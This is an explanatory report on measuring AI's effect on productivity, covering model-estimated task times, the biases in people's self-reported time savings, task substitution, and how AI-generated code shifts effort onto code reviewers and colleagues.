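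In a 2026 analysis of OpenAI's public repository for Codex, Epoch AI had three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimate from the finished code how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked. By this measure, 2% of those days contained at least 24 hours of work in the second quarter of 2025, and 8% did a year later. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share was 1% or less for the rest of 2025, so nearly all of the increase came in 2026.

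Epoch had no record of how long the contributors actually worked, so its data can't give a time savings factor. A day's work estimated at 24 hours without AI might have taken the contributor 6 hours or 16. The estimates are also uncertain, and on the median pull request the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If they are twice too long, the 24-hour day contains only 12 hours of work, which a person could do without AI. Some of the long days may also come from several days' work that a contributor saved to the repository at once. A constant error would matter less for the trend, but the error may not be constant if AI-written code has been getting longer for the same purpose.

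| | METR | Anthropic | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Coding sessions of 7 staff | 100,000 chats | Merged pull requests by 41 people |
| Time without AI | GPT-5's estimate | Claude's estimate | Middle of three models' estimates |
| Human time with AI | Windows with a typed message | Claude's estimate | Not measured |
| Result | Factors of about 1.5 to 13 | A factor of about 5 | 8% of days rated at 24 hours or more |
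| Human effort left out | Reading and testing without typing, and colleagues' reviews | Most checking and editing outside the chat | All of it |

One advantage of Epoch's approach is that it counted only changes that had been accepted into the project, whereas the other two studies had to infer from conversations whether the work was any good.

### How well can a model judge the length of a task?

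All three studies depend on language models' estimates of how long people take. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. On a logarithmic scale, which compares times by ratio, the correlation with the recorded times was 0.46 for Claude's estimates and 0.67 for the developers' own advance estimates. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code. Deng's correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 can't be compared with either figure because it measured agreement with people's estimates rather than recorded times.

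Claude also overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones. Its average error therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and its estimates may be about right in total for a week's work but far off for a single job.

Rewording the question has little effect on a model's estimates. Anthropic found that Claude's estimates under different wordings had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. In *AgentTime* (2026), asking about "a human expert" instead of "a skilled human professional" changed the estimates by only about 3%. This consistency is useful for ranking tasks, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

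Even timing people doesn't produce a single correct answer, because they work at different speeds. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how METR uses human completion times to estimate the length of task that AI models can complete. An error in those times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the estimates by a factor of 2.3. The time a particular developer would have taken without AI can differ just as much from a typical engineer's time.

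Calculating the time AI saves requires an estimate of the counterfactual time and a measure of the time people spend working with the AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tasks its researchers gave to agents by how long a person would have needed. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group required at least one human intervention, so an agent that completes a six-hour task may save less than six hours. In a note on the limits of its own task-length measure, METR (2026) likewise says that calculating the saving requires a record of the time people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

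### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Suppose a developer at the web shop uses an agent to build a dashboard of sales figures. It takes 2 hours, and building it by hand would have taken 10, so the time savings factor is 5. But without AI the developer would never have built the dashboard. They would have spent those 2 hours on something else. The agent therefore hasn't freed any of their time, although the factor of 5 suggests that it saved 8 hours.

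This is task substitution, which means doing different tasks because AI has made them quicker. The developer chose the dashboard over 2 hours of other work, but wouldn't have given up 10 hours for it. If they judged this well, the dashboard is worth somewhere between 2 and 10 hours of their usual work. Counting it as 10 hours overstates the benefit, and ignoring it understates it.

Work that wouldn't have been done without AI seems to be common. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. They gave dashboards as one example. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers only in bands of 20 percentage points, so the 27% figure is imprecise.

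Deng found a larger share in a much smaller sample. One METR staff member would not have done 3.5 of 8 pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. Suppose someone spends 10 hours with an agent on work that would have taken 40 hours by hand, a factor of 4. If they would not have done 47% of that work without AI, the AI replaced only about 21 hours of work, and the factor falls to 2.1. This adjustment is harsh because it gives the extra work no value.

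### Gains in speed and gains in value

When AI speeds up only part of a day's work, the overall speedup is smaller than the speedup on that part. In Deng's example, a researcher spends 4 hours coding with Claude Code, which makes the coding four times as fast, and 4 hours in meetings, where AI saves no time. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings 4, so the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8. The overall speedup factor is 20/8, or 2.5.

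Here "half of the day" means half of the hours the researcher works now. If coding took up half of an 8-hour day *before* AI, those 4 hours shrink to 1 and the other 4 stay the same. The same work now takes 5 hours, so the factor is only 8/5, or 1.6.

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) calls the first calculation uplift on new tasks and the second uplift on old tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. Uplift on old tasks understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time towards work that AI has sped up. Uplift on new tasks overstates it because it is calculated as if people without AI would have done everything they do now.

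How much value rises depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. METR illustrates this with a formula in which the value of a day is the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work. In the current example, the researcher produces four times as much code and the same amount of other work, so value rises by a factor of √(4 × 1), or 2.

| Measure | What it compares | Factor in the example |
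|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | Time for the pre-AI day's work, without and with AI | 1.6 |
| Uplift in value | Value of a day's work, with and without AI | 2.0 |
| Uplift on new tasks | Time for today's work, without and with AI | 2.5 |

The gap between speed gains and value gains widens as AI makes some tasks much faster. The report on a survey by METR (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the rest of the week's work 36, so the overall speed factor is 156/40, or 3.9, but the website may add very little to the academic's research. Workers in the survey reported a median speed gain of 3x and median value gains of 1.4x to 2x.

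METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, and its value is low compared with the time it would have taken by hand. According to *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), these tasks can inflate uplift on new tasks above the gain in value without limit. One of the two researchers started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. The gain felt huge, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

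These comparisons assume that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose the most valuable work. In practice, they may build a dashboard because it's fun, or keep using AI on something that would be quicker by hand. METR says such behaviour could reverse the order of the three measures.

METR also uses task substitution to criticise Anthropic's estimate of the effect on productivity. Anthropic applied the time savings it saw in chats to whole categories of work, such as translating documents. But someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph might never have translated it before, and a large saving on that paragraph is weak evidence of how much faster a professional can translate a contract. METR therefore thinks the estimate is probably too high.

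### Working backwards from output

Kwa (2026) used the amount of code people produce to try to estimate the gain in value. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI sped up nothing else, the square-root formula gives a gain of a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result changes little if code is somewhat easier or harder to substitute for other research work than the formula assumes.

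A larger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, a rough central figure, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Some of the new code may also do things that few people need. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check.

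Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree. The calculation also assumes that researchers haven't started working longer hours.

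## How accurate are people's own estimates of the time AI saves them?

Researchers can ask people how much time AI saves them, rather than use transcripts or finished code to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. But people's answers can be badly wrong. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

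Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The experts first read a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, but their predictions were further off than the developers'.

| Estimate | Change in time per task | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1.61 |
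| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' recollection | −20% | 1.25 |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers judged the length of individual tasks fairly well. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. The working times they reported for each task also gave nearly the same slowdown as the screen recordings, so they misjudged the overall effect even though their own records contained evidence of it. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, which took anything from minutes to hours, and never did the same task both with and without AI. A 19% slowdown is easy to miss under those conditions, but this doesn't explain why the developers believed AI had sped them up.

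### What one study of 16 people can show

The gap is too large to be explained by imprecise measurement of the slowdown. Even if AI had lengthened tasks by only 2%, the lower end of METR's interval, the developers' recollection would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

The developers overestimated AI's benefit by a factor of about 1.5 (their estimate of 1.25 divided by the measured 0.84). People in other jobs or with better tools may misjudge by more or less, so dividing every self-reported factor by 1.5, which would turn a claimed 2 into about 1.3, may not be accurate. These developers knew their code unusually well, more than half had never used Cursor before, and the models are now old. METR knew of no other study that had collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

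Surveys tend to report larger gains than experiments. However, most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so better AI could account for part of the difference.

### Predictions for very small tasks

Experiments with far more people have found a similar error on tasks that take less than five minutes. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 such tasks, including adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and editing a text. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take. Others did them, randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot.

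| | Average prediction | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants predicted their unaided time well but underestimated their time with AI by half. AI saved them 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it made them about 10 seconds slower on the easier versions of the tasks. They expected human help to save about 11 seconds, far less than they expected from AI, so they weren't simply optimistic about help of any kind.

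Using AI didn't correct the error. In another of the team's experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more convinced that it was faster than were people who had done the tasks alone. They also chose AI for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Two short tasks provide much less experience than months with a coding agent, but the METR developers' estimate of the time AI saved them also fell only from 24% to 20% over a whole study.

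### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mainly software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work: how many months they would have needed to deliver the last month's value without AI, what fraction of that value they would have produced without it, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers corresponded to 1.4 to 2 times the value they would have produced without AI.

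The first two value questions should give matching answers. Someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. Yet METR found that the answers differed meaningfully. It had also expected the question about copies to produce larger numbers, because splitting work among several people adds overhead, but it did not clearly find this.

Respondents' median estimate of their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times. This is close to the 1.32 that METR's trial participants had forecast at about that time, but well above the 0.84 that METR measured. Surveys can therefore agree simply because people share a belief, even if it is wrong.

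METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and lowered their answers, which would have made those answers more accurate. The staff may instead have lowered their answers too far, or their work may benefit less from AI.

METR also examined the answers of the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of agents' abilities. A fifth seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The remaining two had given too little information to judge.

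Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI or have thought about it more than most. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have also attracted some less interested people. About two-thirds of respondents gave answers that raised at least one of METR's warning flags, most often by dividing up their working time in an impossible way. METR removed just 10 of 359 responses for poor quality, and says its main findings mostly don't depend on where it set the cutoff.

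### Hours saved by scientists and other workers

Other surveys ask how many hours people save instead of asking for a factor. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, but that average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If a fifth of the scientists had saved nothing, for instance, the average for everyone would be about 5.6 hours.

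The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. Someone in that group who saves seven hours would spend more than 1 hour and 45 minutes checking. An estimate of net time saved should already exclude the checking time, but anyone who forgot to subtract it saved less than 5 hours and 15 minutes.

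Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means the same work would have taken 47 hours without AI, a factor of about 1.2. That is modest compared with the answers METR received; a factor of 3 would mean 120 hours without AI. The two groups do different work, but they may also have understood the questions differently. People asked about hours saved may think of work they would have done anyway, whereas people asked about speed may include tasks they took on only because AI made them quick.

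Averages can also depend heavily on a few people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, analysed answers from 20,275 American workers recruited online. The 9% who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours reported saved. If they reported twice their true saving, more than a quarter of the reported total would be error. METR's check of extreme answers suggests that such large claims deserve particular scrutiny.

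### Why do people misjudge the saving?

One proposed cause is that working with AI feels easier, and people mistake ease for speed. Waiting for an agent may also seem shorter than the same time spent working. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested small tasks with 1,237 people. AI lowered their ratings of effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale without significantly reducing the average time. These ratings were only weakly correlated with time (0.26), so perceived effort is a poor guide to how long a task takes. But the people who predicted the times hadn't done the tasks, so the ease of those tasks can't have misled them. They could only have drawn on earlier experience with AI.

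One developer in METR's study said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which would be sensible if it made their work more pleasant, even if the work took somewhat longer.

If ease does influence people's estimates, self-reports will be especially unreliable for comparing autonomous and mixed-initiative systems. People may overestimate the savings from an autonomous system by a larger factor because it needs little attention while it runs, even if they then spend an hour repairing the result. Self-reports could still rank the two systems correctly if people overestimated both savings by the same factor.

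Forgetting is another possible cause, since people may remember how quickly the AI produced a draft but not how long they spent correcting it. In METR's trial, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, including about 16 minutes spent waiting for the AI and reviewing and cleaning up its output. A developer who forgot all 16 would remember the job as taking 103 minutes, but the developers' recollections imply 80. Forgetting these activities could therefore explain less than half of the 39-minute gap between actual and remembered time, although some correction work may have appeared in the recordings as ordinary testing or coding.

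People may also overlook the time they spend telling the AI what to do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than the 43.3 seconds people had predicted for the whole task with AI.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that people misjudge time savings mainly because they struggle to imagine how long the work would take without AI, though this may be hard for someone who hasn't worked that way for months. METR's developers did nearly half of their tasks without AI, so they had recent experience of both ways of working. The people who predicted times for small tasks were accurate about working alone, although they overestimated the *effort* it would take, at 2.66 on the seven-point scale compared with an actual 2.36. But a two-minute sum is far easier to picture than a two-week software project. The problem could be much worse for today's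 heavy users of agents, and none of these experiments tested them.

Ambiguous questions are the best-supported explanation for disagreement between surveys. If a developer says that AI makes them "50% faster", they may mean that a two-hour job takes 80 minutes or that it takes one hour. In METR's survey, even careful rewording changed the answers. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the error in METR's trial, because the researchers asked specifically about the time tasks took.

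Asking users how satisfied or confident they are can't replace asking them about time. Imai and colleagues examined six kinds of rating by students, and only satisfaction was reliably lower when equally good work took more tokens. Even ratings of speed hardly changed with the number of tokens (a correlation of −0.07), and none of the six ratings was closely related to quality. The study had only 42 students, and a session with many tokens isn't necessarily slow, so their ratings of speed may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests.

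### How to get better answers

Surveys are still useful because they are cheap and can reach people and work that other methods miss. Trials cost far more, especially for work that takes a long time without AI. A survey can cover thousands of people in jobs where nobody could run a trial, and companies can easily survey their own staff.

Surveys also provide information that logs don't. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) studied the software company JetBrains, whose logs recorded how many tokens engineers used but not what they used them for. In a separate survey of 412 employees, those in technical roles evaluated the coding agents they had used that week. In 89% of these evaluations, they had used the agent for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. Counting changes to the code would have missed much of that work.

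The JetBrains survey asked how many hours an agent had saved or lost people in the past week. A week is easier to remember than a year, and because the survey accepted negative answers, people didn't have to choose between zero and a gain. A time diary relies less on memory, since people write down their working time as each task ends. The task records in METR's first trial were much like a diary and proved accurate. But a diary records only how long the work took, so researchers still need a comparison with similar work done without AI. It is also harder to keep when someone runs several agents at once, as METR found in its second trial.

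METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' gains, since they may give less biased answers. Managers can see whether a team delivers more, but they may not know how much effort went into it or how the team would have done without AI. Outside experts' predictions in METR's trial were also inaccurate, which shows that distance from the work isn't enough to make estimates accurate. A manager's answer is probably more useful for checking the value of finished work than for measuring the minutes saved.

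METR also wants to survey the same people repeatedly. Its respondents predicted a median gain in value of 2.5 times for March 2027, and METR could compare that prediction with what they report then. Repeated answers would show how beliefs change without the distortion from surveying a different group each time. They wouldn't remove a constant bias, since someone who always reports double the true gain would look consistent.

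The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence. Some people named more than their entire estimated salary, and employers receive much of the benefit of faster work. Another of METR's proposals is to take away some respondents' access for a month, so that the choice has consequences and people have a reason to think harder about their answers. If researchers also timed the work during that month, they could compare people's estimates with a measured difference for today's tools.

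## Does AI save effort or pass it on to reviewers and colleagues?

People who use AI can report how much of their own time it saves, but they often don't know how long their colleagues spend on the result. Suppose the discount-code bug takes a developer 90 minutes to fix by hand and a colleague 15 minutes to review. With an agent, the developer spends 35 minutes, but the colleague spends 60 because the fix changes more code and the developer can't explain all of it. The developer's time savings factor is 90/35, or 2.6. For the two together, it is 105/95, or 1.1.

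The trials that timed individual developers did not count their colleagues' time. Company records are more useful here because they show what happened to a pull request after its author submitted it.

### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include meetings, code changes, and tasks in Jira, a program for organising work.

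The firms adopted AI at different times. Chen and Stratton used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. If pull requests rise by 30% at firms that adopt agents in March and by 7% at firms that don't have them yet, the estimated effect of the agents is roughly 23 percentage points.

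| After a firm adopted | Lines of code | Saved changes (commits) | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | +12% | +9% | +5% |
| AI agents | +30% | +20% | +23% |

All three increases with agents were statistically significant, but with assistants only the rise in commits was. Finished work did not rise significantly with either. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by the number of Jira issues that firms resolved, which normally happens once the code is in use, and by the number of projects they completed. For agents, the estimates ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. To check whether firms were resolving the same number of issues but larger ones, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

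The comparison assumes that without AI, early adopters would have followed the same trend as other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons largely unrelated to their growth. The assumption fails if firms change something else when they adopt agents. For example, a firm that buys agents to prepare for a big product launch would probably have written more code anyway.

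Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that an engineer told the researchers about a rule change. After some AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required senior staff to approve such code. These rules are another possible reason for longer reviews, because they would add time even if the quality of the code had stayed the same since then. That time would still be effort spent because of AI, but a firm could reduce it by changing the rules.

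Agents might also save effort without increasing the amount of finished work. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggests that developers may spend the time they save on testing or tidying up old code, and that cautious firms may use AI mainly for low-risk jobs. A count of resolved issues would not measure better testing.

The finding about finished work has since become less certain. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November revision with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. In that version, firms with agents wrote 44% more lines of code, opened 35.7% more pull requests and resolved 13.7% more issues. The increase in resolved issues is only borderline significant, but it is higher than the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Better agents or firms learning to use them could explain the change, but the set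 of firms is also different.

### Is longer review more work or more waiting?

According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found that average review time rose by 49% after firms adopted agents. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%, and comments per pull request rose by 35%.

The 49% is almost certainly elapsed time. The nearest equivalent in the November version, as Woodruff reports it, is the time from submission to approval, which rose by 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to begin, and the active review then took 58.5% longer. Even the active review time probably includes a lot of waiting. GitHub, where most of these firms keep their code, records when someone comments or approves but not how long they spend reading. A reviewer who has asked for changes may also do nothing more until the author makes them.

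One junior engineer in the study needed approval from a single senior colleague, who could look at the work only about once a week. The wait adds days to the review time but may not add to the minutes the senior engineer spends reviewing. Conversely, if a firm assigns three reviewers instead of one, approval may come sooner but take three times as much human time.

The extra comments and requests for changes are better evidence of added work, since people have to write and respond to them. The November version also estimates that review labour rose by 43.4% while coding labour fell by 22.7%. If those percentages apply to hours, a team that used to spend 100 hours coding and 30 reviewing now spends about 77 and 43. The 13 extra hours of reviewing offset over half of the 23 hours saved on coding. Total hours would rise only for a team that originally spent more than about half as long reviewing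 as coding.

These are estimates, because nobody timed the work. Firms may also have moved people from coding to reviewing, which could leave total hours unchanged. The benefit would then have to come from finishing more work in the same time. With resolved issues up by about 14% at the staffing levels usual at most firms, effort per issue would fall by about 12%.

### A company that ordered a doubling of output

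*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one mid-sized software company in much more detail, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months, they linked an increase of about 46% to individual use of the tools. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models could have caused it, but so could any other company-wide change.

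Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. That is reassuring about sudden failures, but the number of reverts still grew with the total number of pull requests. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers estimate that each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts as before, 1.8 times as many pull requests overall and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge in immediate repairs.

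Much of the extra work went to reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The table applies the company's review rates to a starting total of 100 pull requests.

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
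| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total, but mostly by approving them without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. A silent approval can follow half an hour of careful reading or a glance at the title, so the number of reviews doesn't measure how much effort reviewers spent.

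Pull requests that received written review comments also remained slow to merge. Before volume rose, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by sending less code through human review rather than by reviewing faster.

So the order did more than shift effort from authors to reviewers, because some reviewing stopped. Whether that is a saving depends on how many errors people would have caught in the 99 pull requests that no human read. Reverts are a poor guide to this because they miss errors that developers repair without undoing the original change, and errors that nobody has found yet. He and colleagues also regard the company as close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. In projects started before 2022, AI raised output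 by only about 12%, and even that increase could be due to chance.

### How much of the extra code reaches users?

A company can merge twice as many code changes without delivering much more to its customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through the later stages of software production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

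They estimated the combined effect of code autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30%. Pipeline Mag reports that in a newer version of the paper, with over 500,000 developers, commits rose by 240% and releases again by 30%.

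Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. This is low, so extra code is of little use without extra human work. For a single stage in which both inputs have equal weight (a simplification for this example), the formula is:

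output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Raising code to 2.8 while human work stays at 1 raises output to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26, so the increase to 2.8 already provides nearly all the gain available from more code. Raising output above 1.26 requires more human work at the later stage, or AI doing part of that work.

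The model fits the estimates, but nobody measured how long people spent on the later stages, so other explanations are possible. For example, developers may put more changes into each release. As Quartz (2026) points out, code written today may also ship months later, and agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. The study covers public projects, not companies' internal software.

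Low demand could be another cause. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any of them. Some of the effort that AI saved may have gone into apps that few people wanted, and faster review would not have prevented that.

### Do the three studies conflict?

Most of the differences between the results disappear once they are sorted by stage. The table uses the November figures for Chen and Stratton.

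| | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues | Demirer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work | 655 firms | One firm | Developers of public projects |
| Pull requests | +36% | +109% per developer, +46% tied to AI use | +150% |
| Finished work | +14% (borderline) | Not measured | +30% |
| Human review | Slower, with more comments | Covers fewer pull requests, with fewer comments | Not measured |

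The estimates for pull requests vary partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use the agents, while Demirer's figure adds up the effects of all three kinds of tool on people who use them. Both available estimates for finished work are far below the increase in code. The company in He's study could have had a similar gap, but the data wouldn't show it because the researchers had no record of completed issues.

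The evidence on review conflicts. In the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers commented more on each pull request, and Woodruff notes that bug reports per developer did not change significantly, as one would expect if reviewers were catching the additional faults. At the company in He's study, most of the additional reviews had no comments. One reason may be that the company's target counts merged pull requests, which gives people an incentive to approve them quickly. Woodruff also suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than average.

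Broader data look more like the data from He's company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others.

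The fall on pull requests without traces of AI could mean that busy reviewers now read everything less closely. But only 17% of pull requests showed such traces by the end, and many developers use AI without leaving any, so the comparison group probably contained AI-written code too. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient among 669 developers in projects that adopted agents. The same happened in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. Reviews have become less thorough in many projects, but these studies can't establish how much of that change AI caused.

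### "Workslop" outside software

Few jobs leave records as detailed as those of software projects, so outside software, most of the evidence on effort passed to colleagues comes from surveys. The best known is reported in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, September 2025), which uses "workslop" to mean AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful, such as a long report that doesn't answer the question. The recipient has to work out what it means, ask for corrections or redo it.

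Of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. If Lijo's analyst accepts an AI draft of a brief in 6 minutes instead of writing it in 90, and a colleague then spends 116 minutes sorting out the wrong figures, the brief takes 122 minutes of human time, 32 more than writing it by hand. The analyst's own records would still show a saving of 84 minutes.

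AI may still save time overall. If each brief saves its author 84 minutes and each bad one takes a colleague 116 minutes to deal with, the total time falls as long as fewer than about 72% of the briefs are bad. The survey asked recipients about bad cases, so it can't show how many AI-made documents were fine. Recipients also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. People sent each other poor work before AI too, and the survey has no figure for how much time that took, so it can't show how much of the two hours is new.

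The two-hour figure is also self-reported, and people may misjudge the time they lost to an irritating document as badly as they misjudge the time AI saves them. The researchers came from Stanford University and BetterUp, which sells coaching and other workplace services and could benefit from concern about the problem. Workslop does shift effort to other people, but the survey is weak evidence of how much.

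Independent reports from software development show the same problem. Scientific American describes engineers who help co-workers finish incomplete programs made with AI, and open-source projects whose main developers lose time to low-quality AI submissions. These submissions are especially burdensome because the sender may have spent a minute on something that takes a volunteer half an hour to reject.

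### Can firms remove the bottleneck?

Slow review may be a temporary problem. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only once they had also reorganised work and trained people, and He and colleagues see the same pattern in their company. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed its own customers, so these companies may have had better experiences than most.

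Moving more people into reviewing has limits. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms picked reviewers at random. A new reviewer would first have to learn the code. Hiring more reviewers would also add to total human effort, even if it shortened the queue.

Automating review could save much more. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These projections depend on AI reviewers being good enough to take over the work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* researchers expect AI to relieve the later stages as it improves.

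AI review tools are widespread but so far lightly used. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of the firms in the August study had used them by March 2026, yet the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. At He's company, they covered 84%.

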